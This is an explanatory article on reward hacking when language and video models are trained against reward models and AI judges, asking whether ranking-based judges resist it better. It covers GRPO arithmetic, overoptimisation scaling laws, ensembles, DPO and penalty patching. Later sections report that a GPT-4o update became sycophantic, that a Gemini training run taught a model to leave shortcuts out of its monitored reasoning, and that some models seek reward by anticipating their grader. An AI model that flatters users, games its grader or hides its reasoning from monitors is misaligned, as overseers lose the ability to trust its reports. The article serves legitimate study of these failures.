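# Reward hacking in language and video models trained against AI judges and learned rewards, and whether ranking-based judges resist it better

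## How a model is trained against a reward model or an AI judge

Reward hacking is a machine learning failure in which a model raises its training score without getting better at the task the score is meant to measure. A program can check whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct, but it can't check in the same way whether a reply is helpful or people in a video move naturally. For tasks like these, developers build a stand-in for human judgement, usually a second neural network, and train the model to score well on it. The stand-in never exactly matches human judgement, and training is very effective at finding where the two differ.

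Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries things and adjusts towards whatever earned a reward. The network being trained is called the policy. The signal it trains on is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the quality that people actually want. This signal commonly comes from a reward model or an AI judge. A reward model is a network that developers train on human preferences or ratings until it can give any output a number. An AI judge is a language model (or a vision-language model, for images and video) that developers prompt or train to assess outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe for a chatbot, in which developers teach a language model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons between answers, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and then run reinforcement learning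 against that reward model. Replacing the human annotators with an AI judge makes the feedback much easier to scale. However, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out, the policy then trains on one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

Their survey also defines reward hacking in symbols. In this notation, r*(x, y) is how good output y really is as a response to prompt x, and r̃(x, y) is the proxy reward. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts probability towards outputs with a high r̃ and lowers r* in the process. Common usage also covers cases where r̃ rises while r* stays the same.

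"Specification gaming" and "reward gaming" mean much the same thing as reward hacking. "Overoptimisation" is the usual word when the proxy is a learned reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to mean optimising so hard against such a model that true quality suffers. Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones, because a policy that hacks its reward can get high rewards on new prompts too. Lambert gives the examples of long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and strings of rare tokens that happen to raise a reward model's score.

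### One training step

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is now a common algorithm for this stage of training, in language models and image generators alike. One step of it goes as follows. The training program draws a prompt, say a request to summarise a news article, and the policy writes a group of G different answers, sampling at random so that they vary. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of mathematics and coding, G is 8. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, also use 8, for 128 prompts at a time. The judge gives each answer a reward r_i, and the program turns that reward into an advantage:

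A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

The mean and standard deviation are computed over the G rewards for this one prompt. Training then changes the policy's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Each answer's contribution to the update is proportional to its advantage. A clipping rule removes a token's contribution once its probability has moved a set fraction in the intended direction.

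Suppose G is four and the judge scores the answers 9, 5, 4 and 2 out of ten. The mean is 5, so the deviations are +4, 0, −1 and −3. Their squares average 6.5, so the standard deviation is 2.55. Dividing the deviations by this gives advantages of +1.57, 0, −0.39 and −1.18. The update pushes the model strongly towards the first answer, strongly away from the last and slightly away from the third, and the second has no effect. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides the sum of squares by the group size, as above, while *RankBuffer* (2026) divides by one less, which shrinks every advantage in this example by about 13 per cent without changing their relative sizes.

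Every token in an answer is assigned the answer's advantage, so if the best of the four summaries contains an invented quotation, the update reinforces the quotation along with the rest of the summary.

GRPO therefore already uses relative scores, whatever kind of judge supplies the rewards. Adding three points to all four scores, or doubling them, leaves the advantages unchanged. Even if all four summaries are bad, the update reinforces the one with the highest score. If all four get the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal. A distractor feature is a property, such as length or a confident tone, that sways the judge but is irrelevant to the criterion. Because only differences within a group matter, such a feature can steer training only when some answers in the group have more of it than others.

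GRPO already makes rewards relative within each group, so it doesn't need a judge that compares outputs to do this. Such a judge can only change the order of the outputs within the group or the spacing between them, because the formula preserves nothing else about the rewards. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) emphasize order in *GRRM*, a study of machine translation: when a reward model ranks two candidates in the wrong order, the update pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Spacing can also cause problems, since dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose outputs all scored nearly alike. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for that reason.

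### The KL penalty

Nothing in the loop so far stops the policy from drifting into strange text that the judge happens to score highly. The usual brake is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. To estimate it, the program takes outputs that the policy has just written and averages the log of the probability the policy gives them, minus the log of the probability a frozen copy of the starting model gives them. The result is zero when the two models agree. Training then aims to

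maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where β sets the price of moving. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* uses 0.04. Older implementations tend to subtract the penalty from the reward itself, while GRPO normally adds it to the loss as a separate term, so that it stays out of the advantage. Either way the charge is heaviest for outputs that the starting model would almost never have written, which is where a good deal of the gibberish is. Lambert calls it the most popular form of restraint in this kind of training as of 2026.

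However, the penalty on distance from the starting model doesn't measure quality, so it discourages a change that improves the answer as much as an equally large change that fools the judge. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like stopping training early, since true quality at any given distance from the starting model was about the same with or without it. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

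### What a reward model learns from comparisons

Saying which of two answers is better is generally easier than giving each a consistent mark, so most reward models learn from pairs. Annotators do sometimes rank more than two. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, they ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such pairs to numbers. It supposes that every output has a score r and that

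P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that either is preferred is 50 per cent. With a one-point gap, the probability for the higher-scoring answer is 73 per cent, and with a two-point gap it is 88. In training, the network scores the answer the annotator chose and the one they rejected, and the program adjusts the network to reduce the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

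The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and Gao and colleagues had to recentre their reward models before they could compare them. The size of the difference can also be unreliable. In their experiment, a large reward model stood in for the human annotators and always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred, however small its lead, so the labels didn't record how close the scores were. The reward models trained on these labels were miscalibrated, and the researchers rescaled the scores afterwards.

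These comparisons are finished before the policy's training starts. The finished reward model is usually a language model with one small extra layer, which takes a prompt and a single answer and outputs a single number. Some versions of the loss train the model on a whole ranking at once, and they reduce to Bradley-Terry when the ranking has two items. Lambert notes that developers use the resulting models in the same way as any other reward model, so even one trained only on rankings scores each output alone.

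### Three things called ranking

"Ranking" can thus mean training a reward model on preference pairs, or either of two quite different operations performed while the policy is learning. These meanings are easy to confuse when asking whether ranking protects against reward hacking.

Rank conversion is a piece of arithmetic on scores that already exist. The judge is pointwise, meaning that it scores one output at a time. The program sorts the scores and throws their sizes away. In the version that Choi and colleagues propose, the best output in the group gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest sit at even intervals between, by the formula 2 − (rank − 1) · 4 / (G − 1). Another version replaces each score with a win rate, the share of comparisons within the group that the output wins, and feeds the win rates to GRPO as rewards. Applied to the four summaries from before, the methods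 give these advantages:

| Judge's score | Advantage from the scores | Rank advantage, +2 to −2 | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +1.57 | +2.00 | +1.34 |
| 5 | 0 | +0.67 | +0.45 |
| 4 | −0.39 | −0.67 | −0.45 |
| 2 | −1.18 | −2.00 | −1.34 |

The summary that scored 5 was average, so GRPO gave it no push in either direction. After conversion to ranks it gets a positive push, because the one-point gap below it now counts as much as the four-point gap above it. Choi and colleagues think this is a good trade because reward models learn from comparisons, which makes the order of their scores more trustworthy than the magnitudes. That seems right, although if the first summary really was far better than the others, the conversion discards that information. The conversion also can't correct a wrong order, so if a reward model favors long summaries and scores the longest one highest,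 that summary still ranks first.

The +2 to −2 scale also makes updates larger. The average squared advantage is 1 under GRPO, but under this scheme it is about 2.2 for a group of four and 1.7 for a group of eight. Choi and colleagues link the larger updates to a faster rise in KL divergence. Two policies trained for the same number of steps under the two rules may therefore have moved different distances from their starting points, which matters when comparing how much each has hacked its reward.

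The remaining sense of "ranking" refers to a judge that receives several outputs together. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes the usual ways to use a prompted language model as a judge. A pointwise judge reads one answer and gives it an absolute score, such as a number from 1 to 10. A pairwise judge reads two answers and picks the better one. A listwise judge reads the whole set and puts it in order, and some listwise judges also return scores. "Ranking-based judge" properly means only a pairwise or listwise judge. A widely copied pairwise prompt, which Lambert reproduces, instructs the judge to compare two chatbot answers, explain its reasoning, and then choose one or declare a tie. It also instructs the judge to ignore the answers' order and length, which suggests its designers worried that these could bias the result.

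A judge that reads the answers side by side may order them differently than if it had scored each alone, because it has evidence it would otherwise lack. Yang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro both ways on the same translations. It ordered 56 per cent of pairs correctly on average when it scored translations in isolation, and 70 per cent when it read them side by side. On a set full of idioms and slang, where the task was to prefer an expert's translation to a machine's, accuracy rose from 51 to 89 per cent. These differences are large, but the translations were fixed and no policy was being trained against the judge, so the results are evidence about accuracy and only indirectly about resistance to hacking.

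GRPO still needs one number per output, and there are several ways to get it. In *Voting with the Graph* (2025), a listwise judge orders the group and the program assigns evenly spaced rewards from 1 for the best to −1 for the worst. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) allows ties. If the judge ranks A first, B and C level, and D last, their win rates are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A pairwise judge can compare every pair, which takes 28 comparisons for a group of eight, and the program counts the wins. *RRC* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer comparisons. The judge compares each output with one reference answer, and the program uses the probability that the judge prefers the output. With this method, the judge never directly compares two of the policy's answers to the same prompt.

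Unlike a reward model's scores, pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A. If those three outputs are the whole group, each has a win rate of one half, so GRPO gets no training signal from them.

Ranking methods often combine two separable changes. The first is that the judge sees the competing outputs together, and the second is that the advantage no longer depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Converting scores to ranks makes only the second change. The judge that Yang and colleagues trained makes only the first, since it reads the whole group, writes a comparison and a ranking, and then gives scores that agree with the ranking but need not be evenly spaced. A pairwise judge with win rates makes both changes. When an experiment replaces a pointwise reward model with a pairwise judge and finds less hacking, the cause could be either change, or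 that the new judge is a different and perhaps better network.

### Image and video generators

Diffusion and flow-matching models, the usual generators of images and video, start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats those steps as a sequence of decisions, so that the kind of policy-gradient update described above can be applied to them. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy sample, and the action is the slightly cleaner sample that comes next. In the formulation given in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025), the reward is zero until the last step, when the judge assesses the finished picture or clip. Flow-matching models normally follow a fixed path from a given patch of noise, which leaves nothing to explore, so the Flow-GRPO method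 adds randomness along the way, as Liu, He and Li (2026) explain in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*. In that method all the denoising steps share the final reward, much as all the tokens of an answer do. If the reward model is a differentiable network, the training program can instead compute how each pixel of the finished video should change to raise the score, and pass that gradient back through the denoising steps into the generator's weights, without needing a group of samples. *Pixel-wise RL on Diffusion Models* (2024) gives the standard reason for using policy gradients instead: rewards are in general not differentiable. A judge that returns only a preference between two clips, or a ranking, provides no gradient to pass back, so training against it has to use policy gradients.

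## Measuring when a rising reward stops meaning better answers

During training, the proxy reward can rise because the answers are improving or because the policy has found a flaw in the judge, and the reward alone doesn't show which. Human ratings at every stage would, but they are expensive, and the effects are small enough that a great many ratings are needed. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, built for InstructGPT, as the truth. This gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs, and optimised a policy against each one while the gold judge scored the same outputs. Others have since used this design, including in a 2026 comparison between judges that score answers and judges that compare them.

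Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxy in two ways: reinforcement learning with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. Raising n makes it more likely that the selected answer is one the proxy overrates.

One of the prompts Gao and colleagues used was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge", which the gold judge scored at 0.48. Among a hundred, the proxy's top answer was a sentence about a tornado. The top proxy score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score had dropped to −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, and among 30,000 answers the proxy's top answer was a definition of a pothole, which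 the gold judge scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold judge makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold judge, and any gap between the gold judge and people is an additional error, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

### The fitted curves

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises, peaks and falls while the proxy score goes on rising. Gao and colleagues plotted this against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling they used the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for a thousand samples and 10.0 for 60,000. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and fitted these curves to the gain:

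best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs how fast the gold score improves at first and β how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The researchers found the formulas by trial rather than deriving them from theory. They chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 samples, then tested it at 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

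The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd. For reinforcement learning it is α − β log d − β, so at the peak log d = α/β − 1. Solving for d and substituting back gives the following:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain has gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

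If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 samples. With 60,000 samples, d is 3.16 and the gold score falls to 0.66, slightly below the 0.70 from picking among five samples.

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.4 for reinforcement learning. The gold score then peaks at 1.79, where log d = 1.5, d = 4.48 and the KL divergence is 20. If β were 0.3 instead, the peak would move to a KL divergence of 106. Because the peak's location depends exponentially on α/β, a developer would need very accurate estimates of both coefficients to predict when to stop from the early part of a run.

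Gao and colleagues also interpret the two coefficients. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, the gold score would rise half as fast as the proxy score and never turn down. They therefore attribute most of the downturn to extrapolation, in which the policy reaches outputs unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were better may keep preferring longer answers long after the extra length stops helping. If they are right, a more accurate judge, ranking-based or not, would raise the gold score more with each training step, but the score would still turn down eventually unless the judge stayed accurate on unfamiliar outputs.

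The rise and fall also occurs outside general instruction following. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports it in legal reasoning models and attributes the failure partly to the policy switching to a different kind of output, so a loss of ability doesn't fully explain it.

### Reward model size, data and distance

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit every size of reward model with the same α, while β shrank steadily as the model grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. The size of the policy mattered less than they expected. A policy of 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less than one of 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. They compared only those two sizes, and they warn that none of these models could deliberately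 manipulate the judge, so the curves may not hold for models that can.

KL divergence also turned out to be a poor way to compare different methods. It grows roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning, but only with the logarithm of n in best-of-n sampling, so reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence for the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead. Comparing judges by either KL divergence or proxy score requires care, because equal KL divergence is a fair basis only if the training methods match, and two judges' scores aren't on a common scale.

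Training the reward model on more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons were no better than one, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons did substantially better. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple law for the effect of data like the one they had found for reward model size.

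Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they argue, the best achievable gain in gold score grows like

√min(log M, K)

If answer quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of m answers lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so even someone who used them perfectly could only choose among 2M candidates they knew anything about. A KL budget of K sets a separate limit of σ√(2K). Once K passes roughly log M, the data can't support any more optimisation, and pushing further risks exploiting the proxy. Ten times as much data raises the useful budget by only 2.3, the logarithm of ten. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by 40 per cent.

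Their experiment updated the gold-judge design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variance, against 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M itself. This is good evidence that the score grows very slowly with M, but weaker evidence for the square root, since plain log M explained 99.0 per cent and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. With the larger proxies and clean labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M. They only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model. Nobody has yet shown that the law holds when a policy trains against the proxy, or with human preferences.

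In the model that Aouad and colleagues analyse, the upper limit holds however the M comparisons are used. A pairwise judge trained on the same comparisons as a scalar reward model therefore has the same limit, though it might get closer to it. A prompted judge could exceed this limit because it draws on knowledge that didn't come from those comparisons.

### What KL penalties and ensembles achieve

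A KL penalty acted like early stopping in the 2022 experiments, so it could prevent the fall without raising the peak. Later experiments also found that the penalty works but can reduce performance. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-judge experiment with open models and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to stop overoptimisation, and the policy ended up markedly worse than it could have been. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar loss in a setting with automatically checked answers, where a coefficient of 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The penalty held the policy to the starting model's mix of accepted answers, which helps only if training would have led to a worse mix. *Gradient Regularization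 Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some recent training recipes omit the penalty.

An ensemble of reward models addresses the proxy's errors more directly. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores. Using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the scores differed, removed overoptimisation from best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 samples. Averaging the scores did not remove it when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single model required, and did not noticeably reduce performance.

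In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences and found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, but some hacks persisted with every ensemble. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and made five reward models from each. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did best. When the largest reward models were used to pick the best of many summaries, the summary chosen by these ensembles beat the starting policy's 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3 per cent for single models. Policies trained against ensembles still learned some hacks. Lists appeared in about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data, but in about half of the policy's answers after training. Summaries doubled in length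 when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual consistency.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this with some simple statistics. If each of J judges makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

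With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.6σ², the same as with 1.67 independent judges. Adding judges without limit only lowers it to 0.5σ², the same as with two independent judges. Independent, unbiased judges would help much more. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with such judges, the shortfall in gold reward shrinks with the square root of the number of judges.

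Penalising disagreement among judges can't expose an error they all share. If every judge overrates lists by the same amount, their scores are the same as if lists really were that much better, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the scores alone. Judges from different developers may share errors too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average verdict of four language models from four families, one of them the policy itself. Accuracy on school mathematics problems improved for a while, then fell as the average verdict kept rising.

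Errors shared by the proxy and the gold judge can also mislead the experimenter. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and again by prompting PaLM 2, which had never seen that data. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more reward hacking, so a gold judge that resembles the proxy is likely to understate the problem.

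### Training on preference pairs directly

Some methods do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, takes the finished comparisons and adjusts the policy until it favours the preferred answers. It treats the policy as its own reward model, with the implicit reward of an answer y to a prompt x defined as

c · log(policy's probability of y / starting model's probability of y)

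where the constant c controls how strongly training holds the policy near the starting model. DPO puts this quantity into the same Bradley-Terry loss that an ordinary reward model uses. The policy generates nothing during training, and no judge scores or compares anything.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation still occurs when there is no separate reward model to exploit. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of c. They measured quality by how often GPT-4, standing in for the gold judge, preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

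The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Under loose constraints, the policies often peaked a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so they don't show that the logarithmic term is needed.

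The proposed cause is that the comparisons leave too much undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the loss depends only on their relative probabilities under the trained policy. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B therefore does no better on the loss than one that gives nearly all of it to C and splits the rest evenly. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so most answers are unjudged, like C. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved probability onto sequences absent from the data.

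These results show that comparisons in the training data give no protection by themselves. They are limited evidence about ranking-based judges, because GPT-4 compared outputs only to evaluate the policies, and its verdicts were never used in training. A pairwise or listwise judge used during training would receive C as soon as the policy began to write it, and could rank it last. That would remove the gap that Rafailov and colleagues describe, but the judge could still be wrong about C, which is also a risk with a scalar reward model.

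### Patching the reward during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep the scalar reward model and correct it as the policy finds its faults. Every five training steps, their method, Dynalize, shows a large language model 32 of the policy's recent answers, with their scores and a label for whether training is about to reinforce them. The model looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour and writes at most one new penalty, such as a rule against stacking several questions in one reply. A smaller model checks every later answer against the current list, and the reward becomes

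reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The program drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers triggers it. All this happens alongside training, without pausing it.

If 12 of the 16 answers in a group trigger a penalty of 0.5, the group's mean reward falls by 0.375, so those 12 answers each lose 0.125 of advantage and the other four each gain 0.375. If all 16 trigger it, their advantages don't change, so the method has to penalize a habit before it appears in every answer.

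Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks and compared Dynalize with training on the reward model alone. For counselling replies, the reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences, and the outside measure was MindEval, a benchmark of simulated conversations scored from 1 to 6. For short stories, the outside measure was a creative writing benchmark scored out of 100.

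| Outside benchmark | Best checkpoint | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Training on the reward model alone produced the higher proxy score in both tasks, but it also made the outputs repetitive. By the end, about 60 per cent of the counselling replies started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Dynalize's final scores beat the best checkpoint of the ordinary runs, so stopping those runs earlier would not have matched them. Its scores still slipped from their peak, which suggests that it slows reward hacking without ending it.

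The model that wrote the penalties also scored the benchmarks, so it might have favoured answers that avoided the habits it had penalised. For counselling, the researchers had two other models score the same conversations. Late in training, Dynalize led by 0.46 and 0.64 points under these models, compared with 0.45 under the original one. A bigger limitation is that the researchers didn't compare Dynalize with an ensemble, a fixed list of penalties or a pairwise judge. The results therefore show that patching a scalar reward works better than leaving it alone, but give little evidence on whether it works better than replacing it.

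Baldo and colleagues tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs illustrating the discovered habits to the original 30,000 or so and retraining it. They then trained a policy against the new version. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent, and the policy's benchmark score again rose and then fell, with mostly different bad habits. The 2022 curves suggest that repeated refitting should do better. If the distance d is split into k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra βd log k of gold score, assuming α and β stay the same throughout. Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, between runs, so they didn't test refitting while the policy is still training, as some work on video generators does.

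## Reward hacking in commercial language models

A company training a commercial chatbot has no gold judge to show when quality starts to fall. It relies on benchmarks, user trials and staff impressions, which are all proxies too. OpenAI and Google have each described a training run in which a reward signal produced unwanted behaviour. OpenAI has also worked with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related risks, to measure how far one model's behaviour depended on what it predicted its grader would reward. None of these three cases compares judges that rank outputs with judges that score them, but they show how reward hacking arises outside controlled experiments and how a laboratory can miss it.

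### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

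OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT replies, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

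A hypothetical example shows how changes that look harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering reply 0.3 higher. If one new signal is added with a quarter of the total weight, the candid reply still leads by 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. If both are added with a quarter each, the flattering reply leads by 0.05 and training reinforces flattery. OpenAI published no weights, and the thumbs data is the only new reward signal it names, so the actual interaction may have been more complicated.

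Users can't rate each new reply during training, so the thumbs signal presumably came from a model that predicts their ratings. That model may have predicted ratings wrongly, or it may have predicted them correctly when high ratings weren't worth maximising. OpenAI's trial before launch suggests the second, because the small number of real users who tried the new model seemed to like it. If that is what happened, a judge that predicted users' approval more accurately would have encouraged the same behaviour, whether it scored replies or ranked them.

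The trial was also a poor check on this reward because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so the test and the reward shared a bias. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same weakness when they evaluated policies with a model trained on the same preferences as the proxy. OpenAI's trials also record which of two replies users prefer when they see them side by side. The company doesn't report those results separately, but they evidently didn't cause concern.

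OpenAI's other tests, on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good as well. None of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Despite these concerns, OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as the wrong call. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy before launches and let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good.

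OpenAI gives no figures for how sycophantic the model was before or after the update. It also does not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested its explanation directly. It calls that explanation an early assessment. Its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), more generally blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Both accounts are plausible, but the published evidence for either is mostly that the behaviour appeared after the changes and that the proposed cause would produce it.

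### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally penalized this written reasoning for shortcuts. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

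Over the course of training, the model's solutions showed 26 per cent more signs of reward hacking, even though its reasoning used terms related to hacking 61 per cent less often. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have wrongly thought the penalty was working.

If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen by only about a tenth, from 89 to 80. The 61 per cent fall is much larger, perhaps because it is based on a word count, and mentions of a hack can be short or long.

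This is optimisation against a proxy, as defined earlier. Google wanted fewer shortcuts, but a penalty based on the model's reasoning also depends on whether the model writes about the shortcut. A policy can avoid the penalty by solving the problem properly or by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning, and the second may be much easier to learn. Suppose GRPO samples four solutions that all take the same shortcut and would each earn a reward of 1, but the three that mention it lose 0.5. The mean is 0.625, so the solution that doesn't mention the shortcut gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, even though all four took it.

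The solution that doesn't mention the trick would still come first if these rewards were converted to ranks. A listwise judge might do better, because seeing three solutions that mention the trick could help it spot the same trick in the fourth. But it might equally be fooled by the fourth because that one looks clean. Google's run doesn't provide evidence for either outcome.

The evidence about the cause is better than in the GPT-4o case because Google had a comparison run. In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That supports Google's conclusion that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacks less. It doesn't show that the pressure caused the 26 per cent rise in hacking, which could have happened anyway as the model got better at finding shortcuts. Cheng also points out that Gemini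 models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so the effect might be weaker in other companies' models. Google uses the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Beliefs about the grader in o3

The Gemini result doesn't require the model to know that a grader exists, because training reinforces whatever happened to escape the penalty. A capable model might instead work out what its grader is likely to reward and act on that, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking with two examples. A program that spins a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of a reward. A coding model that could fake a test result, and holds back only because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward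 without hacking it.

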